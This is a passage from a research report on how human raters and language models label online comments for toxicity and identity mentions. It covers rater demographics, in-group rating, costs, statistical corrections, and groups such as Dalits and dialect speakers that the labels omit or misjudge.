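| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ | Not LGBTQ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Female | Male | 0.95 (not significant) |
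| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

If a rater who isn't LGBTQ calls 20% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ rater would call 29% toxic. Gender, one of the two traits that data sets report most often, made no significant difference.

The LGBTQ effect is much bigger in the Mechanical Turk survey than in the pool experiment, where the equivalent odds ratio is about 1.04. One likely reason is that Goyal and colleagues' recruiters chose people who scored well on the same test, which would have made the pools more alike. The survey also deliberately included many comments with Perspective scores in the range where a pilot had found the most disagreement. Careless participants could have inflated the survey's result too, because someone who clicks at random is more likely than average both to tick a minority identity and to call comments toxic. The survey removed people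 who failed an attention check, but a single check won't catch every careless participant.

Religious and LGBTQ raters both flagged more comments than other raters did, but not necessarily the same ones. An odds ratio for overall strictness doesn't show which comments a group objects to.

The same belief can lead raters to score some comments as more toxic and others as less toxic. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, describe a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues that looked at raters' demographics and attitudes alongside the dialect of the text. More conservative raters gave lower toxicity ratings than other raters to anti-Black statements and higher ratings to text in African American English. Such effects could cancel out across a mixed set of comments and leave an odds ratio close to 1, like the one for conservatives in the table.

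Maurer and colleagues then reanalysed four data sets, including the Mechanical Turk survey and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Their model accounts for how strict each rater is and how offensive each comment is overall, and it shrinks weak effects towards zero. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself.

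Some traits did matter in combination with the text. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older raters' answers more than younger raters'. In D3code, which had raters from 21 countries, women seemed to react more strongly to slurs related to prostitution. How important raters considered it to protect vulnerable people from harm also had a clear effect by itself in D3code.

The method is conservative, so a trait that showed no clear effect may still have a small one. In the Mechanical Turk data, the two clearest predictors were whether the rater was happy to see the comment and whether they wanted it removed. Those answers are nearly toxicity ratings themselves, so they explain little about why people disagree.

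Maurer and colleagues also split the D3code raters into two random halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the clear effects appeared in both halves. A second pool recruited to the same quotas could therefore show rather different patterns.

### Comments about the rater's own group

The statistical model behind the Measuring Hate Speech corpus assumes that a rater's reluctance to see hate in a comment is the same for every comment. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption. They estimated each rater's reluctance separately for comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, using the 4,276 of the corpus's 10,000 raters who had rated both kinds.

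After adjustment for how hateful the comments were, the median Black rater's odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when it was white. The figure for white raters was 0.97. In a second analysis with eight racial categories, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more likely to see hate in comments about their own group. Latino raters were not, although the data included plenty of their ratings.

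Relative sensitivity to comments targeting Black people differed by race, and it was also higher among liberal, non-religious, female and queer raters than among conservative, Christian, male and straight raters. Most individual raters showed no significant difference between the two kinds of comment, but they had each seen at most about six relevant comments on average, far too few to detect a modest difference in one person.

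For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans through Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform. Three people from the group a post was about (in-group) and three from outside it (out-group) rated each post. The 6,822 posts consist of 2,520 computer-generated statements from ToxiGen and 4,302 versions that place the statements in an invented conversation.

The two groups' labels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Each group had only three raters per post, so chance alone could produce a disagreement rate this high. If a quarter of all people would call a post toxic, two random groups of three would reach different majority verdicts 26% of the time.

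The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a real difference, since chance would make each group the stricter one about equally often. Out-group raters gave higher toxicity ratings than in-group raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. The disagreements were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

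The results for Black people and those of Sachdeva and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Sachdeva and colleagues measured whether raters were stricter about comments targeting their own group than about comments targeting another group. A Black rater who is lenient overall could be relatively strict about comments targeting Black people and still rate those comments lower than a white rater would.

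The two studies also asked different questions. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so out-group raters had to guess how that group's members would react. Some may have called a post toxic out of caution. Sachdeva and colleagues used ten questions about the comment itself, such as how insulting or violent it was. A designer can't assume that adding in-group raters will always make the labels stricter or always more lenient.

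### Disagreement inside communities

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied an especially difficult case, slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed. They chose 100 posts for each of three words, the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Six Black raters judged the n-word posts, six LGBTQ raters judged the f-word posts and nine women judged the b-word posts, for a total of 21 raters.

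The raters said whether they would want a post reported as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. Agreement was low on every question, with alpha never above 0.33.

| Slur | Alpha if the author is in the group | Alpha if the author is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| b-word | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| n-word | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Black raters may have largely agreed with one another despite the negative figure. If nearly all of them wanted nearly every post by an outsider reported, alpha could still be around zero.

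Interviews with seven raters suggested some reasons for the disagreements. One trans interviewee didn't use the f-word because they thought of it as a word for gay men to reclaim. Others had grown up outside the United States, in places where people used some of the words differently.

The raters also had to judge short posts without knowing who wrote them, even though the author's identity can change the answer. For posts with the n-word, Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's identity-attack score with the share of raters who wanted the post reported. The average difference was 0.14 if the author was assumed not to be Black and 0.42 if the author was assumed to be Black. Recruiting more Black raters wouldn't resolve that difference, because the text alone doesn't show the raters or the classifier who wrote it.

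Chance and colleagues recruited a small, unusual sample through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in artificial intelligence, and gave the raters no training. They included no out-group raters, so the study can't show whether members of a community disagree more than other people do. The alphas for reporting a post are mostly a little below the alpha of 0.27 for toxicity in the Mechanical Turk survey, where the comments were more varied and probably easier to rate.

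### Should in-group raters decide?

Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group ratings should be the gold standard for toxicity towards a group. Goyal and colleagues more cautiously recommend having a specialised pool of raters check comments that mention an identity. In-group raters are more likely to recognise coded insults and to know when a word is harmless among friends, and they are also the people the abuse would drive away.

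One objection is that demographics explain very little of the disagreement between raters. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single demographic trait explained at most 6.2% of the variation in answers to the same item in D3code, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations. Across the three datasets, two raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups.

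DICES is a useful test because each conversation has 123 raters. Xu and colleagues found that race was the strongest demographic predictor of the answers, but that demographics had only a weak influence overall. Even with 123 raters, each of the data set's 48 combinations of traits has an average of only two or three raters per conversation.

Group differences can matter even when they explain percentages as small as these. Suppose half of a comment's raters belong to the group it mentions, and 60% of them call it toxic, compared with 45% of the other raters. A majority vote among members would label the comment toxic, but a majority vote among the others would not. Group membership would still explain only about 2.3% of the variation in answers, and two raters from the same group would agree about two percentage points more often than a mixed pair.

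The percentages are also averages over many items, so a large gap on comments about one group could disappear among comments on unrelated topics. But the percentages are equally consistent with no gap on most comments, so they don't support in-group authority either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that demographic effects are small but systematic, and easier to see in group averages than in individual answers.

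Experiments with Perspective's cut-off also suggest that individual differences matter more than group ones. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* compared different cut-offs with people's answers about whether they wanted to see a comment. A single cut-off for everyone matched 37% of the answers. Separate cut-offs for each age group matched 44%, while separate ones for LGBTQ and other people were no better than the single cut-off. Personal cut-offs matched 68%, but the researchers seem to have fitted and tested each one on the same 20 comments, which would exaggerate the improvement.

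The other main objection is that no rater speaks for a whole group. The study of reclaimed slurs supports this, and so does *ModelCitizens*, where alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group the posts were about. With that much disagreement, another three in-group raters would often have given a different label, so it seems wrong to call any three people's verdict a gold standard. But this is no reason to prefer outsiders, who also disagree with each other and know less about the group.

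How much authority in-group raters should have depends on the question. For "would this make Muslims leave the discussion?", the goal is a representative sample of Muslims. For "would this make people leave?", Muslims are only part of the relevant population. For "does this comment mention Muslims?", anyone who understands the reference can answer, and being Muslim matters only where it helps a rater recognise a reference to Muslims.

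The evidence supports including in-group raters and reporting their answers separately, but not replacing everyone else with them. A few in-group raters can't settle the label of a single comment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 45% on one comment, a team would need about 170 in-group raters and 170 others. Averaged over 500 comments, the same gap would have a margin of error of only about three points with five raters from each group, if each comment had different raters. In-group raters are therefore much more useful for showing whether a scheme is systematically too strict or too lenient about a group than for correcting individual labels.

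Sachdeva and colleagues suggest training majority raters to be as sensitive as minority raters, partly so that minority raters don't have to judge all the attacks on their own group. That would make sense for coded insults that raters outside the targeted group don't know. Applied to every group, though, it could make labels worse where outsiders are already too strict, as they seem to be with posts about LGBTQ people in *ModelCitizens*.

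### The cost of a separate pool for each identity

Using in-group raters requires enough raters from each identity as well as enough comments about it, whereas a single pool of general raters can judge comments about every identity. Suvarna and colleagues kept only 8 of ToxiGen's 13 groups, partly because Prolific had enough raters from those 8.

Suppose a team wants five ratings from women for every comment in the Civil Comments training data that mentions women, and five from transgender people for every comment that mentions transgender people. The platform has 20,000 raters, of whom half are women and 1% are transgender, and a quarter of each group takes the job.

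| | Women | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 53,429 | 2,499 |
| Ratings needed | 267,145 | 12,495 |
| Available raters | 2,500 | 50 |
| Comments per rater | 107 | 250 |
| Toxic comments per rater | 15 | 53 |

Far fewer comments mention transgender people, but each transgender rater has to read more than three times as many toxic comments, many of which will be attacks on transgender people.

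Recruitment can also be slow and expensive. For the study of reclaimed slurs, 54 people signed up over several months and 21 finished. They received $45 for labelling 100 posts, or 45 cents per post, while the Mechanical Turk survey paid $1 for 20 comments, or 5 cents each. Raters answered different questions in the two tasks, and the survey's pay was low, with the typical participant earning less than $5 an hour. But a team with only 50 possible raters has little choice about what to pay.

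In-group rating also makes the toxicity labels depend on the identity labels, because the team must know which group a comment mentions before choosing the raters. If only 21% of the labels for a rare identity are correct, as in the earlier example, almost four out of five comments sent to the in-group raters would not be about their group.

When a comment mentions two groups, a team must decide which group's raters should judge it. Of the 300 posts with slurs, 25 contained more than one of the three words studied, and one woman who rated posts with the b-word was uncomfortable judging those that also attacked groups she didn't belong to. A team could recruit people who belong to both groups, but they will be harder to find than members of either one. It could also ask raters from each group, but would then need a rule for resolving disagreements between them.

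A cheaper option is to use in-group raters only for a sample of the test set. With 500 comments for each of Jigsaw's 24 identities and five in-group ratings per comment, a team would need 60,000 ratings, less than a sixth of the number Goyal and colleagues collected. The team would still have to find enough Buddhist raters and raters with intellectual disabilities.

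## Using language models in place of raters

Language models make labels cheap enough that a team no longer has to limit how many it collects. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on sorting posts about academic research into five categories. Several of the best could process 50,000 posts for a few dollars. At $3 per 50,000, labelling all 2 million Civil Comments would cost about $120, compared with roughly $260,000 for Jigsaw's identity ratings under the assumptions used earlier. Asking more questions about each comment would cost more, but a model could still check every comment for 200 identities.

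Accuracy then becomes the main limit. Suppose 0.02% of the 2 million comments mention a group, and a model finds 90% of these 400 mentions but wrongly marks 0.1% of the other comments. The model makes 360 correct marks and about 2,000 false ones, so only about 15% of its marks are right. Running the same model again hardly helps, because it mostly repeats its errors. When *"You" Is Not Toxic* relabelled about 60,000 comments with Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.4% of the toxicity labels changed.

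People can remove most of the false marks by checking the comments that the model marked. With three raters per comment, this takes about 7,000 ratings, whereas finding 360 mentions in randomly chosen comments would take about 5.4 million. But the checkers never see the 40 mentions that the model missed, which are among almost 2 million unmarked comments.

### Identity mentions

Marking which identities a comment mentions is probably the easier task for a model, since there is usually a right answer. But there is little direct evidence, because recent studies mostly cover which group a comment targets. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) compared how experts, crowd raters and ChatGPT labelled targets. The experts' and the crowd's labels were closer to each other than to ChatGPT's. Agreement on the "other" category was poor for everyone,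 at 0.26 or less. A team using a model could partly avoid that category by asking about Sikhs, Jains and Rastafarians separately.

A language model should at least find mentions of identities more accurately than a word list. In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), a study of French news headlines, a list of 17 terms found 64% of the mentions of women, and a list of 20 found 81% of the mentions of Muslims. The list for Jews found 97%, but 30% of the headlines it marked were marked wrongly. A language model should also recognise "same-sex marriage", which even TIDE's large lexicon lacks. How often it recognises such phrases probably varies between identities, so an average score isn't enough.

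Researchers can test language models against existing human labels, including those in Civil Comments. *HebID* (2025) adds 5,536 sentences from Israeli politicians' Facebook posts, labelled for twelve identities. Someone would still have to check by hand the cases where the model and the human raters disagree, because some of the model's apparent errors will be the raters' mistakes.

### Toxicity

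For toxicity, the model has to copy somebody's judgement. *"You" Is Not Toxic* compared seven models' labels with the crowd's on Civil Comments. Two of the models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, are recent, and the other five are open models from 2024 and early 2025: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B, OLMo-2 7B, Granite 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. When each model flagged as many comments as the crowd did, its agreement with the crowd was between 0.21 and 0.33, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is on the same scale as alpha. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the crowd's labels, most of which are based on four raters each.

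When given the raters' question and its four answers, Haiku labelled 22% of comments toxic and Sonnet 27%, compared with about 7.6% for the crowd. Many of the extra flags were on comments containing the word "you". Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The gap was about as wide among comments in which no rater had seen any kind of toxicity.

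The word "you" is itself part of the reason Haiku flags harmless replies. When the researchers changed "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Deeper replies address people more often, so toxicity seems to rise as discussions continue when Haiku labels them, while the crowd's labels show a slight fall. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false trend steeper, and so did letting it reason for longer.

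#### Errors by identity

A model can agree well with human labels overall and still treat some groups differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested this with HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, using versions of the same sentence that differed only in the group named. Two other studies compared models with human raters on more varied text.

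| Study | Models | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Song | DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all run in September 2026 | 421 sentence templates, each with seven groups |
| *Rating the Raters* | Nine models, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5,990 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 2024 and early 2025, plus open models and moderation tools | 669 posts from ModelCitizens |

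All four of Wang and Song's models had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, above 0.95. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, the models often described hatred of women as "personal dislike". Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't eliminate the gap.

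For harmless sentences, most of the apparent differences between groups disappeared when the wording was the same. These differences came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

In *Rating the Raters*, all nine models labelled real comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater did. After allowing for each model's general strictness, the study found that all nine applied the label more readily to comments targeting Muslims, and most applied it less readily to comments targeting gay people. A researcher who used these labels would overstate hatred of Muslims relative to hatred of gay people. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally applied the label less readily and the less capable ones more readily, so a new version of a model could change the comparison between groups.

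Suvarna and colleagues used in-group raters' labels as the standard. GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash matched those labels on 68–70% of posts, only a little less often than out-group raters, who matched them on 72.5% of posts in the full data set. The test set has about 84 posts per group, so the result for each group has a margin of error of about ±10 points, which is too wide to show which groups a model handles worst.

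Combining several models, like adding raters, can't remove the errors they share. In Wang and Song's study, all four models got the same sentence wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Many of these sentences were abuse aimed at individuals, which the models labelled as hate speech but HateCheck did not.

### Simulating particular raters

A team that can't find enough transgender raters might ask a model to answer as one, usually by describing the person in the prompt. Xu and colleagues found that answers produced this way matched human ratings "moderately well".

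Another method is to train a model on individual raters' answers and demographics. Xu and colleagues built one with separate components that can specialise in different kinds of rater. On the toxicity data from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, it had the lowest average error in every demographic group. However, the model also learns a profile of each rater, so this result doesn't show how much the demographics contributed. Xu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned Llama model in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) beat text-only models but didn't benefit from the demographic information.

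Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, report a clearer gain. They tried to predict each rater's own answer in the same toxicity data and in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The last row of the table is calculated from their label counts.

| Method | F1, toxicity | F1, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.486 | 0.415 |
| Text, with a separate output for each rater | 0.543 | 0.608 |
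| Text and demographics, three versions | 0.616–0.645 | 0.687–0.725 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Adding demographics seems to raise the text-only score by 0.13–0.16 for toxicity and 0.27–0.31 for hate speech. However, the text-only model is a very weak baseline. It was trained on majority labels but tested on individual answers, and it did little better than guessing. Of the answers it predicted to be "toxic", 45.3% were, compared with 44.6% of all answers in the test.

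The gain over the model with a separate output for each rater, which is a fairer comparison, is 0.07–0.12, but even that may not come from demographics. Many raters had only about 20 labels or fewer, too few to train a separate output well. Zhang and Çöltekin also split the data by text rather than by rater, so about two-thirds of the toxicity raters in the test data, and nearly all the hate speech raters, were also in the training data. Age, race, income, religion, politics and the other traits together may fit only one or two people, in which case a model given those traits can use them to recognise a strict rater. Testing that model on new raters would settle whether the gain comes from demographics.

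Simulation is least reliable for groups with few real raters, which are the groups a team most needs to simulate. If a data set has only three Buddhist raters, a model has little data to learn from, and the team has too few real answers to check the simulated ones against.

### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A hybrid design has a model label every comment and people label a random subset. The subset shows how far the machine labels are off, and the team corrects the total accordingly. One such method is prediction-powered inference. To estimate the share of comments that are toxic, its formula is:

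corrected share = human share in subset + λ × (machine share in all comments − machine share in subset)

The basic version sets λ to 1, whereas setting it to 0 would ignore the model. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible.

For example, suppose a model flags 22.3% of all comments. People label a random 1,000 of them and call 8.0% toxic, while the model flags 24.0% of the same 1,000. The sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of toxic comments than the full set, so the estimate should come down. It falls to 6.3% (8.0 + 22.3 − 24.0) with λ at 1, but only to 7.7% with λ at 0.19.

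The smaller correction is better if the model is like Haiku, which flagged 65.0% of the toxic comments and 18.8% of the others in a sample where 7.5% were toxic. With 1,000 human labels, these rates give the following standard errors:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.83 |
| Basic correction (λ = 1) | 1.34 |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.19) | 0.80 |

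The basic correction is worse than using the human labels alone. The tuned one makes 1,000 human labels as useful as about 1,090, a small gain for labelling the whole archive. If the model found 90% of toxic comments and flagged 1% of the others, the tuned standard error would be 0.39, and 1,000 human labels would be as useful as about 4,450. The hybrid design should therefore work better for identity mentions than for toxicity, provided that models mark mentions more accurately.

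#### Corrections for regression studies

Machine errors can also distort the relationship between two variables. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan showed this in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), using Perspective's scores for the identity-labelled part of Civil Comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but its scores produced a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity that the human labels didn't support.

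Its errors were also related to race. TeBlunthuis and colleagues write that Perspective was more likely to wrongly flag comments disclosing a racial or ethnic identity, although Jigsaw's labels record mentions of an identity, not disclosures. The direction of the errors is also uncertain. In the project's script *design_example.R*, on code.communitydata.science, the errors have a correlation of about 0.1 with both "white" and "black". The script subtracts Perspective's label from the human one, so a positive correlation would mean that Perspective missed more toxicity in those comments.

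Their correction, called maximum likelihood adjustment, models how the machine makes mistakes. When a comment has no human label, the method allows for both possibilities:

P(machine flags it) = P(flag if toxic) × P(toxic) + P(flag if not toxic) × P(not toxic)

All four probabilities on the right can depend on other variables, such as the identity mentioned. The method finds the values that best fit the human and machine labels together. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested it in simulations, not on Civil Comments, using 100 to 400 human labels and classifiers that were about 73% accurate. It was the only one of four corrections that worked in every scenario they tried. It assumes the human labels are correct, which is a strong assumption for toxicity.

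A model's error rates can also differ between identities, so correcting its estimates with a single set of rates can make them less accurate. Suppose 28% of comments about gay people are toxic, and a model flags 65% of the toxic ones and 30% of the rest, or 40% overall. Correcting this with the 18.8% false-positive rate for comments in general moves the estimate from 40% to 45%, further from the true 28%. *"You" Is Not Toxic* reports a real case in which a standard correction with one set of error rates more than doubled Haiku's false trend.

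#### Enough human labels for each identity

The human-labelled subset must contain enough comments about each group to estimate separate error rates. If 0.6% of comments mention transgender people, 1,000 random comments will include about six. If about 25% of the comments about a group are toxic, a team needs about 290 human-labelled comments about that group to estimate this share to within five percentage points. For 24 identities, that is about 7,000 comments, or 21,000 ratings with three raters per comment. For 200 identities, it is about 174,000 ratings. Both totals are far below Jigsaw's 2.6 million identity ratings, but they exclude the extra ratings needed if the team has to find the comments by searching at random.

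The model's identity marks let people check marked comments at a higher rate than the rest. Suppose the model marks 12,000 of 2 million comments as mentioning transgender people, and people check 500 of these and 5,000 of the rest. As in an enriched sample, each checked comment has a weight equal to the number of comments it stands for, which is 24 if the model marked it and about 398 if it didn't. One missed mention found among the 5,000 would count as much as about 17 mentions found among the marked comments.

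*"You" Is Not Toxic* proposes Threadsafe, a similar method that chooses comments for human labelling, favouring those that affect the result most and are hardest to predict. In simulated audits, its 95% intervals were reliable with as few as 250 human labels. PPI++ samples evenly, and in some settings its intervals contained the true value in as few as 55% of audits, because a small even sample rarely includes the few comments that affect the result most. Those comments were in short threads, but the same problem would affect rare identities.

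### Models judged by their own labels

If Haiku labels both the training and the test comments, a classifier that copies Haiku perfectly will score 100%, even though it flags half of the harmless comments that say "you" four or more times. Similarly, Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label data sets and to train language models to write less toxic text, then used Perspective to grade the results. A model that shared Perspective's biases would therefore get a better grade than one that avoided them.

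Haman's test has a milder form of the problem. He kept a label only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on it, and then checked it himself. The best cheap models matched 97–99% of these labels, but this measures their agreement with three larger models on posts that all three labelled the same way. The posts were also synthetic.

Using a different company's model as the judge only partly solves the problem, because models share many errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations wherever possible. Old human labels may not be enough, because Civil Comments has been public since 2019 and current models may have seen its labels in training. Comments written after a model's training ended would avoid that problem, but people would have to label them.

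## Groups the labels leave out or misrepresent

Jigsaw's raters could not mark a comment as being about Dalits, the people ranked lowest in South Asia's caste system, because none of the 24 identity labels covers caste. Indigenous peoples, immigrants and age groups have no label of their own either. Jigsaw labelled some other groups, but later researchers merged them or left them out of their tests. Classifiers also wrongly flag comments for their dialect or slang, even when the comments name no group.

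### Groups with no label

Raters who read "My Dalit colleagues have organised a book fair" could tick "Hindu", "other race or ethnicity" or nothing, so the comment may well end up in the background. "Hindu" could also be wrong, because many Dalits follow other religions. A comment about the Cree fits "other race or ethnicity", but no box suits a comment about immigrants or pensioners.

Other researchers treat caste as a category of its own. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of language resources for India, lists caste-based hate data sets. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which studies caste and religion in language models, cites work on caste discrimination outside India, in Great Britain. Neither the list of data sets nor Civil Comments can show how often toxicity classifiers misjudge comments about Dalits.

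A classifier's good results for the labelled groups don't show how well it works for groups the labels leave out. The table gives results for two invented classifiers, A and B, tested on 10,000 harmless comments.

| Harmless comments | Number | Wrongly flagged by A | Wrongly flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention women | 1,500 | 75 (5.0%) | 75 (5.0%) |
| Mention Muslims | 500 | 25 (5.0%) | 25 (5.0%) |
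| Background | 8,000 | 400 (5.0%) | 419 (5.2%) |
| Comments about Dalits, within the background | 20 | 1 (5%) | 20 (100%) |

Without a caste label, the team sees only the first three rows. B flags every comment about Dalits, but its background rate rises to just 5.2%, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the team would conclude that B treats everyone equally.

Fixing a classifier for the labelled groups may not help other groups. Similarly, the training text Jigsaw added about some identities did not help with short comments about Black and Asian people.

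### Groups merged or dropped

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of data sets for testing whether machine-learning models still work when the mix of data changes. Its version of Civil Comments covers eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white), each with at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments.

| | Jigsaw's labels | Kaggle competition score | WILDS |
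|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 24 | 9 | 8 |
| Disability | four labels | psychiatric or mental illness only | none |
| Asian and Latino | one label each | none | none |
| Jewish | own label | own label | part of "other religions" |
| Transgender | own label | none | part of "LGBTQ" |

The last column no longer includes any disability. Yet Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) had already used a list of terms for disabled people to look for bias in text classifiers, as Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) note in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*. The Kaggle score kept mental illness, but a good result on that label would be little evidence of how well a model handles comments about wheelchair ramps or sign language.

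Merging identities into one group hides differences between them. Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective's bias towards high toxicity scores was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people. WILDS groups comments about Jews with those about Hindus, Buddhists and atheists, so a classifier could do badly on comments about Jews without this showing clearly in the group's results.

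The same can happen to transgender people. Jigsaw's training data has about four comments that mention gay people for every one that mentions transgender people. If a classifier were right on 80% of the comments that mention gay people and 50% of those that mention transgender people, it would be right on about 74% of them overall, assuming that no comment mentions both.

Researchers have reused the WILDS list for years. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) tests Perspective's later multilingual models on the same eight identities. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses these identities to test a new training method, and *Fisher-Glass Learning* also uses the WILDS version of the data.

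The usual result is "worst-group accuracy". Researchers split each identity's comments into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 overlapping groups, and report the lowest accuracy among them. *A New Generation of Perspective API* quotes earlier results for DistilBERT, a small language model:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 56.0% |
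| Training that gives more weight to the groups with the worst results | 89.9% | 70.0% |

The second method does clearly better on the worst of the 16 groups. But it lowers average accuracy by 2.3 points, and these figures can't show whether part of that drop comes from comments about disabled or Asian people.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in African-American English, a score of 95%. Neither sentence mentions a group, so neither would get an identity label.

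*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines two sets of tweets labelled by workers on Figure Eight, the platform that Jigsaw also used. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model based on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. They then trained a classifier on each set and measured how often it wrongly applied the main label for bad language.

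| Training data | Label wrongly applied | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25,000 tweets | "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| About 100,000 tweets | "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Raters labelled 77% of the tweets in the smaller set offensive, which would make any classifier more likely to label tweets offensive. In the larger set they labelled only 27% abusive, but the error rate was still almost six times as high for tweets in African-American English.

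These error rates are calculated as if the raters' labels were correct, but the raters were themselves a source of bias. Sap and colleagues asked new raters on Mechanical Turk about 1,351 tweets from the two sets. When raters were given no information about dialect, they answered that a tweet in African-American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race.

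The tweets were the same each time, so a difference in rudeness between dialects can't explain the drop. However, some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the raters were white, so the experiment doesn't show how African-American raters would have judged the tweets.

Adding a dialect label to Civil Comments would therefore not be enough to measure this bias. Suppose the data contain 100 harmless comments in African-American English, and raters wrongly call 30 of them toxic. If a classifier flags the same 30 and 5 others, its actual false-positive rate is 35%, but the measured rate is 7% (5 of the 70 comments that the raters called harmless). A fair test would need new toxicity labels from people who know the dialect.

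Perspective has a similar problem with playful insults. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used it to score tweets from prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists. Perspective failed to recognise mock rudeness among friends, which earlier research on LGBTQ speech had described as a way of coping with hostility.

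Perspective defines toxicity mainly as rudeness, and people can argue for white supremacy politely, so the comparison with white nationalists is less damning than it sounds. But a website that hides high-scoring posts would still hide many of the drag queens' tweets before the white nationalists' tweets.

### Errors outside the United States

Ghosh and colleagues found errors in both directions when they tried Perspective on sentences relevant to India.

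| Sentence | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for "muslims" who are suffering | 0.67 | The same prayer for "people" | 0.36 |
| A complaint about "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists | 0.18 | The same complaint about "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| "Let it go!" after an abusive Hindi word | 0.10 | "Let it go!" after the equivalent English word | 0.97 |

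A moderator relying on these scores would review a harmless remark about Tamils and miss the Hindi abuse. A label for Tamils could help a researcher find the wrongly flagged remark, but no identity label would help find the missed abuse, because the insult doesn't mention a group.

Ghosh and colleagues searched for such errors without choosing the groups in advance. They collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they looked for words that were unusually common in the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic, and removed those equally common in toxic tweets elsewhere. The number of words left ranged from 260 for Jamaica to 666 for India.

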